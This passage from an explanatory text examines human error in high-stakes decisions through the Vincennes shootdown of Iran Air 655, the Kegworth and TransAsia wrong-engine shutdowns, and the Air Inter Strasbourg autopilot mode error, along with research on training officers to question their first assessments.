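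Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's inquiry, had unusually good records. The ship's Aegis combat system, which links its radar, displays and missiles, had recorded on tape the aircraft's position second by second and many of the operators' button presses. In *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Fogarty compared the tapes with the crew's memories and often found that they differed. The tapes do not cover the consoles of Captain Will Rogers and his two senior advisers, so nobody can say what those three men called up on their screens.

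### Seven minutes over the Gulf

The crew had good reason to expect an attack. US warships were protecting tankers during the Iran-Iraq War, and in May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had attacked one of the warships, USS Stark, by mistake. The Navy then made clear to its captains that they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. In late June 1988, Iran moved at least one F-14 to Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airfield. US intelligence had also warned of a possible attack over the 4 July weekend.

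When Flight 655 took off, the Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats, after some of them had fired on its helicopter. After one of the ship's guns jammed, it turned so sharply to keep the other gun on the boats that books and equipment fell off the desks in the combat information centre, where the crew tracked threats.

The times below are local, and Fogarty had to estimate some of them. Distances are in nautical miles.

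| Time | Distance | Recorded altitude | What happened in the combat information centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 miles | 900 feet | Operators label the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:20 | 34 miles | 6,160 feet | The identification supervisor reports a possible F-14 |
| 10:21 | 29 miles | 7,000 feet | An officer tells headquarters that the ship will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
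| 10:22 | 20 miles | About 10,000 feet | Rogers decides to wait |
| 10:23 | 16 miles | 11,230 feet | Later in this minute, an operator starts reporting a descent |
| 10:24 | 12 miles | 12,370 feet | Rogers turns the firing key |

The missiles hit the aircraft less than 40 seconds after he turned the key. The aircraft was at 13,500 feet and had climbed continuously since take-off.

### How the airliner became an F-14

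Standing orders told crews to treat every aircraft coming out of Iran as an assumed enemy. The identification supervisor checked the airline timetable, but Flight 655 was running 27 minutes late. He also read its transponder, a radio that answers an electronic query with a code. Military and civilian aircraft both use Mode III codes, but only military aircraft use Mode II. About three minutes into the flight, the supervisor saw a Mode II code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. The tapes contain only Mode III codes for Flight 655.

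The military code, which appeared only once, probably came from a different aircraft. The supervisor had set his equipment to receive replies from the distance of Bandar Abbas. This setting did not follow the aircraft he had selected, so unless he changed it by hand, the equipment was still set to the airfield's distance as the airliner flew away. Atmospheric conditions that day could have carried a signal from a military aircraft on the ground there.

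The supervisor announced a possible F-14 on the internal voice circuit, and another crew member tagged the aircraft's symbol "F-14" on the large screen. Several people remembered hearing about an F-14 from the ship's signals intelligence team, but that team denied reporting one. Others remembered seeing the Mode II code on their own equipment. According to an account of the tapes quoted by Snopes, a fact-checking site, nine consoles were following the airliner and all nine showed Mode III. The crew thought they had several confirmations of an F-14, but may have had only one stray signal. This is the same problem as with the three valve readings that came from a single sensor.

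Some evidence suggested that the aircraft was not a fighter. It was climbing inside a civilian air corridor, and the ship detected none of the radar signals a fighter might send out. At about 10:21, an officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR" (a commercial aircraft), and Rogers raised his hand to show he had heard. A minute later, he let the aircraft pass the 20-mile line because the expected radar signals were missing. "Fixation" is therefore a poor description of Rogers at that point, though it fits some of his team better.

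A smaller warship, USS Sides, was about 18 miles away and tracked the same aircraft. Two of its crew thought the aircraft was an Iranian airliner and remembered telling a superior, who did not remember hearing this. The captain of the Sides judged that the aircraft was no threat and turned his attention elsewhere. A crew could therefore read the evidence differently, but the comparison is not a fair test of whether a fresh observer judges better, because the aircraft was not heading for the Sides and its captain had an easier judgment to make.

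### The descent that did not happen

When the aircraft was between 15 and 12 miles away, the tactical information coordinator, who passed on details of air contacts, began reporting that it was losing altitude. He repeated this whenever there was a gap on the voice circuit, because he was afraid the gun battle would make his superiors forget about the aircraft. Eventually he was shouting. Twenty to 30 seconds after the first report, Rogers decided to fire.

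The coordinator's console and the console of the officer beside Rogers should both have shown the altitude rising. That officer was Rogers's main adviser on air threats, and he passed the reports on without checking them. He later testified that he had no reason to doubt the people reporting to him. He was also describing the air and sea situation to headquarters by radio. Rogers had recently moved him there from another post, which a less experienced officer then filled, and this removed a second check on what the operators reported.

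The crew had the correct altitudes. In the ship's radio warnings to the aircraft, they gave its altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000, so someone listening to the whole series could have heard that it was climbing. But the large screens that the senior officers watched could not show altitude live. An operator had to read it as a number on a small display at a console, and had to remember an earlier number to tell whether it was rising.

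A mix-up between two aircraft may have contributed. The Vincennes first gave Flight 655 the track number 4474, then changed it to 4131 to match the Sides. Another ship soon gave 4474 to a friendly military aircraft more than 100 miles away. An operator on the Vincennes called up 4474 for five seconds and got that aircraft, which was flying at 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered Flight 655 at 445 and 450 knots, although its recorded speed was about 380. The similar speeds may be a coincidence, and the friendly aircraft seems to have dropped out of the system before the coordinator's reports began, so the mix-up is at best a partial explanation.

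### The Navy's explanation and the disputes over it

Because the tapes and the testimony differed so much, Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist for help. They suggested that "scenario fulfillment" could apply, in which people who are sure of what is happening may reject data that do not fit and misperceive new data as fitting. General George Crist, whose command had ordered the inquiry, accepted this, together with stress and fatigue, as the most reasonable explanation of the coordinator's reports.

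The idea resembles the way a frame shapes what people notice, but it goes further. The operators at Three Mile Island saw that the pipe temperature was high and explained it away, whereas the coordinator, on this account, reported a change that his display did not show. No one can confirm from the tapes that this happened in his mind, and the specialists arrived after the hearings had closed. The idea also doesn't explain why other people in the same room read the altitude correctly for most of the flight. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the misread altitude the most puzzling mistake and noted that investigators had not been able to reconcile it with the data.

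Crist and Crowe also disagreed about how much the reports of a rapid descent mattered. Crist thought the last one might have been pivotal. Crowe argued that Rogers would probably have fired anyway, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack, and a contact with no identification at all would have remained an assumed enemy. If Crowe was right, the default label of "assumed enemy" did more harm than the imagined descent, because it meant the crew needed proof that the aircraft was harmless, and they had only minutes to find it. Crist ordered a correction to the instruction that applied that label to everything leaving Iran.

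Crowe said that Aegis had worked as designed, but he wanted the large screen changed to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and to separate crucial information from the rest. Blaming the displays in part is compatible with blaming the operator's "scenario fulfillment", because a strong expectation has more influence when the number that would correct it is hard to see.

The Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* that Crowe, in his first public account, had described a plane diving at over 500 miles an hour outside its normal corridor. Fogarty found that the plane was slower, climbing and inside the corridor. He also found that the Vincennes had entered Iranian territorial waters during the gun battle, although its radio warnings described it as being in international waters. In its case at the International Court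 of Justice, Iran maintained that the ship had destroyed the airliner in Iranian airspace.

Crowe placed the main responsibility on Iran, which had let an airliner fly into a battle, and called the flight crew's failure to answer the warnings negligent. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO, 1989), a United Nations agency, investigated separately and found that the flight crew were properly qualified, with no indication that they were unfit. Five of the nine warnings went out on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. The Aviation Safety Network, drawing on ICAO's work, considers it uncertain whether the pilots would have quickly recognised that the other four were meant for them.

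### Recognising a pattern, then questioning it

The Stark's crew did not stop an attacker, while the Vincennes's crew killed people who posed no threat. Teaching officers simply to hesitate would make mistakes like the Vincennes's rarer but mistakes like the Stark's more common.

Cohen, Freeman and Wolf (1996), in *Metarecognition in Time-Stressed Decision Making*, proposed the recognition/metacognition model of how experienced people handle this problem. Recognition supplies a quick answer, and "metarecognition" is checking and improving it. Cohen, Freeman and Thompson (1998), in *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making*, describe the model in detail, using interviews about nine incidents in which naval officers had to decide whether to engage a contact whose intent they did not know.

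The process has five steps:

1. **Recognise a pattern.** A fast, low aircraft heading for the ship from an unfriendly country suggests an attack.
2. **Decide whether there is room for doubt.** In what the researchers call the "quick test", the officer asks whether the risk of delay is acceptable, whether a mistake would be costly, and whether the situation is unfamiliar or doesn't quite fit. Unless all three answers are yes, the officer acts on the first assessment.
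3. **Look for weaknesses.** The officer looks first for gaps, then for evidence that conflicts, then for assumptions that nobody has tested.
4. **Correct them.** This can mean collecting more data, recalling something relevant, or changing an assumption and seeing what follows. Filling a gap can expose a new conflict, so steps 3 and 4 often repeat.
5. **Stop.** When the quick test no longer favours more thought, the officer acts on the best assessment available.

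In one of the incidents, an aircraft came from the direction of Iran, flying low and straight, without answering transponder queries. Everything suggested an attack except its slow speed. The officer responsible for air defence asked why an attacker would fly slowly. The pilot might be searching for the ship by eye, but then he would not be flying straight. Someone on shore might have told him where the ship was, but he was not heading directly for it. He might be searching by radar, but the aircraft was sending out no signals. The only explanation left was that the pilot planned to fire blind, which the officer thought unlikely. The officer held fire and pointed the ship's fire-control radar at the aircraft as a warning. The pilot then switched on the transponder and identified the aircraft as friendly.

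The officer could explain away evidence, as the operator in the valve example did, but unlike the operator he kept track of how many doubtful explanations his assessment now needed. Cohen and colleagues compare adding such explanations to stretching a spring, which eventually snaps back, so that the evidence counts as conflicting again. They also found that experienced officers gain time for this kind of thinking. Less experienced officers tended to be ready to shoot once the ship was within the official range of the enemy's weapons. More experienced officers asked at what distance this enemy had actually fired in the past, and prepared their own weapons to respond faster if necessary.

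The model is based on officers' memories of their own incidents and, like the data-frame account, is more descriptive than predictive. Its value depends largely on whether people can learn and use its steps.

### When another check is worth the delay

Cohen and colleagues say that more thought is worthwhile when its expected benefits exceed its costs, but they do not turn the quick test into a formula. In simplified form, a check is worth making if:

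chance of being wrong × chance that the check shows it in time × loss avoided > cost of delay

In a made-up example, a captain thinks there is a 10% chance that an approaching aircraft is an airliner. A glance at a second display would reveal an airliner half the time, and would never make an attacker look like one. Shooting down an airliner would cost 300 lives, and so would a successful attack on the ship. The expected benefit of the glance is:

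0.10 × 0.5 × 300 = 15 lives

Suppose the delay raises an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point. There is a 90% chance that the aircraft is an attacker, so the expected cost is:

0.90 × 0.01 × 300 = 2.7 lives

The captain should check the display. If it shows nothing unusual, the chance that the aircraft is an airliner falls to about 5%. A second, independent check of the same quality would then save about 8 lives on average. But the aircraft is closer now, and if waiting adds five percentage points to an attacker's chance of success, the delay would lose about 14 lives on average, so the captain should act without checking again.

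The rule's weak point is its first number, the captain's estimate of the chance that the aircraft is an airliner. A captain who is wrongly sure of an attack, and puts that chance at 1%, calculates that checking would save 1.5 lives on average and lose about 3, and so never checks. The officers who most need to check are therefore the least likely to think it worthwhile. This is one reason to use the quick test's question about whether anything in the situation is odd, since an overconfident officer may still notice something odd. Cohen and colleagues also cite evidence that people, including experts, tend to be overconfident when they estimate such probabilities directly.

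The crew of the Vincennes would have needed little time to check the aircraft's altitude. At 380 knots an aircraft covers about one mile in ten seconds, which is long enough to read a number twice. Rogers had already let the aircraft come from 20 miles to about ten, and missiles that Iranian fighters carried could reach 13 miles, so letting it come even one mile closer added risk. That risk was small compared with the value of what the check could have revealed. But Rogers relied on others to read the display, and the officer beside him saw no reason to check.

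### The training experiments

Cohen and colleagues turned the model into a course for the US Navy's Tactical Decision Making Under Stress programme. Officers learned to build a story around an assessment, including what should already have happened if it were true, and then to test that story against the evidence. They also practised imagining that an infallible crystal ball had told them their conclusion was false even though the evidence was accurate, and they had to explain how that could be. Each time they found an explanation, the crystal ball rejected it and demanded another.

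An officer on the Vincennes who imagined that the "F-14" was an airliner would have had to explain the military code. One obvious explanation would have been that the code came from another aircraft, and the supervisor could have tested this by changing the distance setting on his equipment.

The researchers tested the course twice. In the first study, at the Surface Warfare Officers School in Newport, Rhode Island, 40 officers received 90 minutes of training, while 20 others heard a lecture on problem solving and discussed problems from their jobs. In the second, at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, 35 officers, about half of them from the Navy, received four hours of training, including practice in a simulator. This study compared the officers before and after the course and had no untrained group.

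Each officer worked alone through two simulated emergencies, one before the course and one after it, with the order varied between groups. The simulation stopped three times, and each time the officers wrote down what they thought a particular aircraft or ship intended, what else it might intend, what evidence conflicted with a given assessment, and what they would do.

| Measure, per pause | Newport, untrained | Newport, trained | Monterey, before | Monterey, after |
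|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of conflicting evidence | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Explanations of conflicting evidence | 0.4 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Alternative assessments | 3.3 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| Officers with a contingency plan for firing | 6% | 13% | Not analysed | Not analysed |
| Agreement with the expert, in one of two scenarios | 43% | 77% | 60% | 81% |

The clearest improvement was in the amount of conflicting evidence officers found, which rose by more than half in both studies. At Newport, the differences in explanations and alternatives could have been due to chance. At Monterey, officers also gave more arguments for their assessments, and an expert who did not know which answers came from trained officers rated the arguments as no worse than before. The officers there relied less on an aircraft's speed, course and altitude, and more on matters such as whether the ship was a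 sensible target. Officers' confidence did not fall in either study.

The evidence that the officers reached better judgements is weaker. The researchers compared the officers' assessments with those of an expert, the retired officer who had designed the scenarios. In each study, training brought the officers closer to his assessment in only one of the two scenarios and made no difference in the other. At Monterey, the gain was statistically reliable at only one of the three pauses. The researchers also treated greater agreement among the officers as a sign of accuracy, but four people on the Vincennes agreed that the airliner was descending when it was climbing.

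Only the Newport study measured what officers would do. In the scenario where training helped, an approaching aircraft could have been taking part in a sea rescue or using one as cover for an attack. Trained officers were more inclined than untrained ones to offer help, and less inclined to send fighters or aim radar at the aircraft. Both differences fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.077 and 0.081). The course improved the considerations officers named, and sometimes their assessments, but the studies did not establish that it improved their actions.

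Even the stronger results provide little evidence about how officers would perform under time pressure. The officers answered while the simulation was paused, and the questions explicitly asked for conflicting evidence and alternatives. Asking explicitly made the comparison fairer, because untrained officers also knew what the researchers wanted. But no officer had to remember to doubt an assessment while an aircraft was closing on the ship. At Monterey, part of the gain may also have come from getting used to the simulator, since many of the officers were new to this work.

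Cohen, Freeman and colleagues report in *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment* that, in a further test with the US Army, training did not reduce officers' confidence or make them oversensitive to new information. This eases the worry that teaching officers to doubt their assessments makes them indecisive, but it is not an independent replication, because two of the same researchers helped run the test.

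All of this training was for individuals. On the Vincennes, the false report that the aircraft was descending came from a trusted colleague, and the officer who suggested it was an airliner got a raised hand in reply. By 1998, Cohen and colleagues were testing a version of the training for teams at Newport. In regular updates, leaders state their current assessment and what is missing or contradictory in it, and team members play the role of the crystal ball for one another.

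## Kegworth: a wrong diagnosis that seemed to be confirmed

On the evening of 8 January 1989, one engine of a British Midland Boeing 737-400 failed on the way from London Heathrow to Belfast, and the two pilots shut down the other one. The noise, shaking and smoke went away. The pilots had nearly 19 minutes to discover their mistake, more than twice as long as the crew of the Vincennes had. The damaged engine lost power as they came in to land at East Midlands Airport, and the aircraft crashed beside the M1 motorway near the village of Kegworth. Of the 126 people on board, 47 died.

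In *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire*, Trimble (1990) used the data and voice recorders to reconstruct the flight for the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch.

| Time | Since the failure | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 20:05:05 | 0 | A fan blade breaks in the left engine at 28,300 feet |
| 20:05:24 | 19 seconds | The captain orders "throttle it back" and the first officer closes the right throttle |
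| 20:05:48 | 43 seconds | The captain orders a shutdown, then decides to wait |
| 20:07:12 | 2 min 7 s | The first officer shuts down the right engine |
| 20:12:28 | 7 min 23 s | The captain starts to review what happened, and radio calls interrupt him |
| 20:20:03 | 14 min 58 s | The captain adds power on the left engine, and its vibration returns to the top of the scale |
| 20:23:49 | 18 min 44 s | The left engine loses power |
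| 20:24:43 | 19 min 38 s | The aircraft hits the ground |

When the captain asked which engine was causing the trouble, the first officer answered, "It's the le... it's the right one." He then closed the right engine's throttle, as he intended, so the error was in the diagnosis. He could not remember afterwards what he had seen on the instruments. The left engine's fan speed was swinging between 99% and 74% while the right engine ran steadily. But the swings paused for six seconds, and Trimble thinks the first officer may have looked during the pause.

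### Why the shaking stopped

A jet engine's compressor pushes air backwards through rows of spinning blades, and each row raises the pressure. The outer part of a fan blade broke off, which disturbed this airflow and unbalanced the fan. The airflow repeatedly broke down, and each time hot gas surged forwards from the combustion chamber with a thud that shook the aircraft. The imbalance also made the blade tips rub against the soft seals around them, producing a burning smell. The smell reached the cabin and flight deck because the air conditioning draws its air from the engines.

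A surging engine recovers more easily with less fuel. The autothrottle, which adjusts the throttles to hold a set fan speed, normally opened the throttle when the fan slowed. But if the speed fell more than 10% below the target, it temporarily switched to a lower setting to avoid overdriving an engine that was not responding. About 20 seconds after the blade broke, the pilots disconnected the autothrottle so that they could throttle back the right engine. By chance, it had just switched to the lower setting for the left engine, and the left throttle stayed there. The surging stopped, and the left engine settled at a fan speed slightly lower than before.

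The final recovery began almost exactly when the right throttle closed. The pilots probably did stop the shaking, but by disconnecting the autothrottle rather than by throttling back the engine they had blamed.

The vibration from the unbalanced fan continued. Many passengers still felt it, and the left engine's vibration gauge stayed at the top of its scale for about three minutes, but the pilots noticed neither sign. The first officer remarked on some smoke that remained after they closed the right throttle, but the captain remembered it clearing once they had shut the right engine down. By then the left engine's blades had probably worn away the seals they could reach, and the captain was reducing the left engine's power for the descent. Seeing the smoke clear finally convinced him that he had been right.

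### How much an improvement proves

The less likely an improvement would be if a diagnosis were wrong, the more it supports that diagnosis. The pilots had no reason to expect a damaged left engine to quieten just as they closed the right throttle. Their training had not covered how disconnecting the autothrottle affects a surging engine.

In a made-up version of their problem, the pilots start out 60% sure that the right engine is damaged, which is odds of 3 to 2. If they are correct, throttling it back stops the shaking 95% of the time. If the left engine is the damaged one, they think the shaking would stop anyway only 5% of the time. The improvement is then 19 times as likely if they are right:

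3/2 × 95/5 = 28.5

Those odds are a probability of about 97%. But suppose that disconnecting the autothrottle would calm a damaged left engine half the time:

3/2 × 95/50 = 2.85

The probability that the right engine is damaged is now only 74%. If the pilots next see the left vibration gauge at maximum, they should divide the odds by nine, because that reading is nine times as likely if the left engine is damaged as if the right one is.

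| Chance of the shaking stopping if the left engine is damaged | Belief in the right engine at first | After the shaking stops | After also reading the left gauge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 97% | 76% |
| 50% | 60% | 74% | 24% |

Pilots who think such a coincidence is rare would still blame the right-hand engine after reading the gauge. They would be reasoning correctly from a wrong estimate of how likely the coincidence was. Trimble judged that only an exceptional crew would have questioned whether its action had caused the improvement, which seems fair.

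Even so, the pilots could have tested the link. Trimble thinks throttling back the right engine would have been a sensible first step if they had then tried the left one. They could also have reopened the right throttle. A damaged engine should have started shaking again, but the right engine was healthy and would have run smoothly. They had a reason not to try this, because they thought the engine might be on fire. But shutting it down made their mistake harder to find, because they no longer had a healthy engine's readings to compare with those of the left engine, which was running hotter than usual for its speed.

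### The evidence within reach

The vibration gauge was the best evidence in the cockpit. In later tests it reached full scale within two seconds of a failure this severe. The captain said he rarely looked at such gauges because he thought they were unreliable. On older aircraft they often were, because they also picked up vibration from rough runways and other sources. Airlines removed them from several types, including the DC-9, which he had flown for British Midland. The 737-400's system filtered out vibration that did not match the speed of the engine's rotating parts, but his training had not drawn his attention to this improvement. His distrust, like that in the earlier valve example, made sense for unreliable instruments, but this gauge was no longer unreliable.

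The gauge was also hard to see. Its pointer was a short row of lights next to a brighter digital display of the same colour, and no warning came on when the reading reached maximum. The captain had flown the 737-400 for 23 hours and the first officer for 53. British Midland had no simulator with the new instruments, so a pilot might first see abnormal readings on them during a real emergency. In a survey of 120 pilots after the accident, 64% of those at British Midland and 39% of those at other airlines said the display did not draw attention to rapid changes.

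Trimble nevertheless attributes the first mistake to haste, not to a failure of the display. Boeing and British Midland taught pilots to study the instruments before acting. But no checklist covered vibration and smoke together, and almost every engine problem the pilots had practised in a simulator ended with a shutdown.

The captain also thought the smoke was coming forward from the cabin, and he believed that cabin air came mostly from the right engine. This reasoning would have worked fairly well on other aircraft he had flown. On the 737-400, the left engine supplied some of the cabin air and also fed the flight deck directly, so smoke on the flight deck was better evidence of a fault in the left engine. Trimble doubts that the captain had time to reason this way before he gave the order, and thinks he probably just accepted the first officer's answer. The captain's theory may have made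 that answer easier to believe afterwards.

People in the cabin had much clearer evidence. Many passengers and all three flight attendants at the back saw fire or sparks from the left engine. The captain then announced that the right engine had been causing trouble and was now shut down. Some passengers were puzzled, but none raised it with the cabin crew. Trimble suggests they may have assumed the captain had misspoken or knew more than they did. The attendants said they had not heard him name an engine. They also knew that pilots dealing with an emergency do not welcome interruptions. The attendants could have offered the kind of fresh view that helped Woods's simulator crews, but they had no reason to think the pilots needed it.

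The captain asked the senior cabin attendant whether there had been smoke in the cabin. The attendant said yes, but damage to either engine would have caused smoke there. If the captain had asked whether anyone had seen something wrong with an engine, and on which side, he would probably have discovered the mistake.

### The interrupted review

At 20:12:28, the captain asked, "Now what indications did we actually get?" He had listed only vibration and smoke when air traffic control called with a new heading, a further descent and a new radio frequency, and he did not return to the question.

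This was the crew's best chance of finding the mistake themselves. The captain was going back to the original evidence, and neither item he had listed showed which engine was at fault. If he had gone on to ask what evidence there was against the right engine, he would have had only the first officer's answer, his own theory about the smoke, and the fact that things had improved.

The review might still have failed, because the left gauge had fallen to about two units out of five, slightly above normal, and the first officer might have repeated his answer. The captain would probably have needed to ask the cabin crew what they had seen. He had time, because the left engine ran for another 11 minutes. Trimble thinks the pilots could still have restarted the right engine when they added power at 20:20. That increase sent the left gauge back to maximum, but neither pilot remarked on it.

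Trimble thinks a longer review could have made the captain realise that the crew might have shut down the wrong engine. He also takes the captain's failure to resume the review as a sign of confidence. Both can be true, since someone who thinks a problem is solved has little reason to return to it.

The workload made it harder for the captain to return to his question. He was flying by hand, and the first officer had just spent two minutes trying to program the flight computer for an unplanned airport. After the radio calls, the first officer began the approach checklist, and then a controller asked the captain to make a test call to the airport fire service, which did not answer. The crew finished the approach checklist, as they had finished the interrupted shutdown checklist. A printed checklist shows what remains to be done, but nothing in the cockpit reminded the captain that he had left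 a question unanswered.

### The recommendations and TransAsia 235

The investigation made 31 recommendations, many of them about engines, seats and cabin floors. Several dealt with the evidence the pilots had missed or never received:

- Teach pilots what modern vibration gauges can tell them, and add a warning that draws attention to a gauge at maximum.
- Tell pilots that severe engine vibration can bring smoke or a burning smell into the cabin.
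- Let pilots practise with electronic displays in a simulator before they fly passengers.
- Train pilots and cabin crew together for emergencies.
- Consider more simulator training in making decisions when no procedure fits.
- Speed up research into cameras that would show pilots the outside of the aircraft.

Trimble also recommended that the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the UK regulator, review whether controllers should offer a separate radio frequency to a crew in an emergency. A separate frequency would have reduced the radio traffic during the captain's review, though the calls that cut it short were for his own aircraft. The transport secretary, Cecil Parkinson, told Parliament that the CAA had already begun to act on the recommendations, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 18 October 1990 vol 177 cc862-3W* (1990).

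In June 1989, fan blades broke on two more 737-400s and both crews identified the damaged engine, which was some early evidence that the gauges could help. A Dan-Air crew relied on the vibration gauge alone, because the other engine instruments looked normal to them. A British Midland crew also saw a low, unsteady fan speed. But the investigators had published their first advice about the gauges by then, and 737-400 pilots had an obvious reason to look at them. The Dan-Air aircraft also kept vibrating even after the crew shut the engine down, so they had no false sign that the problem was fixed.

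On 4 February 2015, TransAsia Flight 235, a twin-propeller ATR 72, had just taken off from Taipei when a fault turned the right propeller's blades edge-on to the air, so it stopped producing useful thrust. A pilot shut down the working left engine 46 seconds later, according to AINonline's *Report Says TransAsia Pilot Shut Down Wrong Engine* (2015). The aircraft stalled and fell into a river, killing 43 of the 58 people on board. Eight seconds before the crash, the captain said, "Wow, pulled back the wrong side throttle," as quoted by Chen and Jiang in *Pilot in crashed TransAsia flight shut down plane's only working engine*.

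This crew had no false confirmation. Shutting down the left engine removed their remaining power, and the captain recognised the mistake within a couple of minutes, but by then the aircraft was too low to recover. The Kegworth crew had time to recover but little sign that they had made a mistake. This captain's words could fit either a slip of the hand or a wrong diagnosis, but FlightGlobal reports that Taiwan's investigators found the crew had not carried out the procedure for identifying the failure.

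They also criticised the airline's management and the Taiwanese regulator's oversight, according to AINonline's *TransAsia Crash Report Cites Pilot Error* (2016). The captain had failed a simulator check, as AVweb's *TransAsia ATR-72 Stalled After Engine Failure* notes, and had been marked as needing more training in emergencies.

TransAsia 235 therefore tests only some of the Kegworth remedies. Better vibration gauges were irrelevant to a propeller fault, and the recommendations were addressed to a British regulator. One accident also cannot show whether wrong-engine shutdowns have become rarer. That would require comparing the number of wrong-engine shutdowns with the number of engine failures. But both crews had instructions to identify the failed engine before acting, and neither followed them, so the instruction alone is evidently not a reliable safeguard when pilots feel they must act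 within seconds.

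## Pilots who did not know which mode the autopilot was in

On 20 January 1992, Air Inter Flight 148, an Airbus A320 from Lyon, was descending through cloud towards Strasbourg when it hit a mountain near Mont Sainte-Odile. Of the 96 people on board, 87 died. The crew had 58 seconds from the start of the descent to the impact, far less time than the Kegworth pilots had. The voice recording contains no sign that either pilot realised how fast the aircraft was sinking.

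The leading explanation is that the captain wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees but instead set a rate of 3,300 feet a minute. The French Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) calls this "quite probable", not proven. The recordings did not establish what the captain had done at the autopilot's control panel, so the investigators listed every possible cause and used the evidence to rule some out.

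### How 3.3 degrees could become 3,300 feet a minute

An A320 pilot can set a descent by its angle in degrees, using flight path angle mode, or by the number of feet to lose each minute, using vertical speed mode. The pilot sets either value with the same knob and switches between the modes with a button.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in *Airbus A320-111*, explains that both settings also appeared in the same window. An angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3", and a rate of 3,300 feet a minute appeared as "-33" because the display left off the rate's last two zeros. Only the decimal point and a label naming the mode distinguished the two.

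The difference in the descent was large. At 145 knots over the ground, an ordinary speed for a final approach, an aircraft covers about 14,700 feet a minute. A slope of 3.3 degrees drops 0.0577 feet for every foot forward:

14,700 × 0.0577 ≈ 850 feet a minute

3,300 / 850 ≈ 3.9

The aircraft therefore sank nearly four times as fast as a normal approach requires. It was flying faster than normal, at 180 to 192 knots, but even at that speed the descent rate was about three times the 1,000 feet a minute or slightly more needed for a 3.3-degree slope.

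The autopilot was probably in vertical speed mode because of how the A320 pairs its modes. Vertical speed goes with heading, the direction the nose points, and flight path angle goes with track, the aircraft's path over the ground. A controller using radar was giving the crew headings to fly, which were easiest to follow in heading mode. Air Inter's procedure was to switch to track and flight path angle before turning towards the runway. The Commission thinks the captain may have delayed the switch to make the headings easier to fly.

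He may then have forgotten to switch, or pressed a nearby button that changes the altitude display between feet and metres. The Commission found it equally credible that he knew he was in vertical speed mode but entered the number he remembered from his briefing, in which he had calculated the angle as 3.3 degrees.

The Commission considered a fault in the panel much less likely. Eight months after the accident, one A320 panel passed on values that its pilots had not set, but this was the only such fault known in about 1.4 million flying hours. Reports suggested that pilots chose the wrong mode and failed to notice for some time about once every 100,000 hours, roughly ten times as often. The Commission warned that the reports undercount such events.

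Forgetting the button or pressing the wrong one would be an execution error, but it would leave the captain wrong about the autopilot's mode. Woods's nuclear crews often caught execution errors, but here the result seemed to match the intention, because a captain who meant to set 3.3 and glanced at the window would have seen two threes.

### Fifty-eight seconds

The times below are in Universal Time, an hour behind local time.

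| Time | Since the descent began | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 18:19:39 | 0 | The aircraft leaves 5,000 feet |
| 18:19:56 | About 17 seconds | The vertical speed display is amber, with its pointer at the end of the scale |
| 18:20:05 | 26 seconds | The aircraft drops below the correct path |
| 18:20:09 | 30 seconds | The captain notices the high airspeed and starts to extend the airbrakes |
| 18:20:19 | 40 seconds | The aircraft is about 550 feet below the minimum height for its position |
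| 18:20:21 | 42 seconds | The captain says they will have to watch the descent |
| 18:20:37 | 58 seconds | The aircraft hits the mountain |

For the first 26 seconds, the aircraft was not yet too low, so the crew could not have found the problem by comparing their height with their distance from the airport. The best evidence was the vertical speed display, which stayed amber until the impact, but neither pilot mentioned it.

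The rising airspeed was also evidence, because the engines were already idling and the aircraft was accelerating only because it was descending steeply. The captain responded to the speed without asking what was causing it. The airbrakes could slow the aircraft, but the autopilot kept it descending at 3,300 feet a minute.

Both pilots were concentrating on lining up with the runway. They had changed their planned approach when the controller warned of a delay. The aircraft then turned too tightly and ended up left of its course, and the co-pilot was helping the captain correct this. The captain's remark about the descent is the only sign that he was worried about height. The co-pilot immediately reported that they were reaching the correct course, and the Commission thinks this drew the captain's attention back to direction. At Kegworth, too, an interruption had ended the captain's best chance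 of finding his mistake.

A routine check could have prompted the same doubt. The approach chart gave a minimum height at nine nautical miles from the Strasbourg beacon, but neither pilot called it out as they passed that point. Doing so would have shown them, 18 seconds before the crash, that they were far too low.

Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, who explained evidence away, the Strasbourg pilots mostly do not seem to have looked at it, so revision failed at the first step. The Commission connects this partly with inexperience. The captain had flown the A320 for 162 hours and the co-pilot for about 60, and neither had previously flown an aircraft with screens instead of dials. The Commission cites a 1993 estimate that pilots need some 800 hours in such an aircraft to form a clear idea of what they do not know about it. The two men had also never flown together before and spoke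 little, according to the FAA.

### From mode errors to automation surprise

A simple device, such as the wall unit in the cold room, changes mode only when someone changes it. Modern autopilots also change modes by themselves, for example as they approach a chosen altitude. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) calls these "indirect mode changes". They can leave a pilot mistaken about the mode even if the pilot has pressed nothing wrong.

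Suppose a controller clears an aircraft to climb to 10,000 feet. As it nears that altitude, the autopilot switches to a mode for levelling off. The controller then changes the clearance to 9,000 feet, and the pilot enters the new number. In some aircraft the autopilot no longer responds to that setting, so the aircraft keeps climbing, even though the same input would have worked a few seconds earlier.

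An automation surprise occurs when the crew expects the automation to do one thing and finds it doing another. Woods and Sarter say the risk is greatest when three conditions coincide:

- The automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction from the crew.
- The pilots have gaps in their mental model of how it works.
- It gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

The Strasbourg accident meets the third condition and probably the second, but not the first, since the aircraft began descending when the captain commanded it. The pilots also seem not to have been surprised, because as far as the recordings show, they died without discovering that the autopilot was doing something they had not intended.

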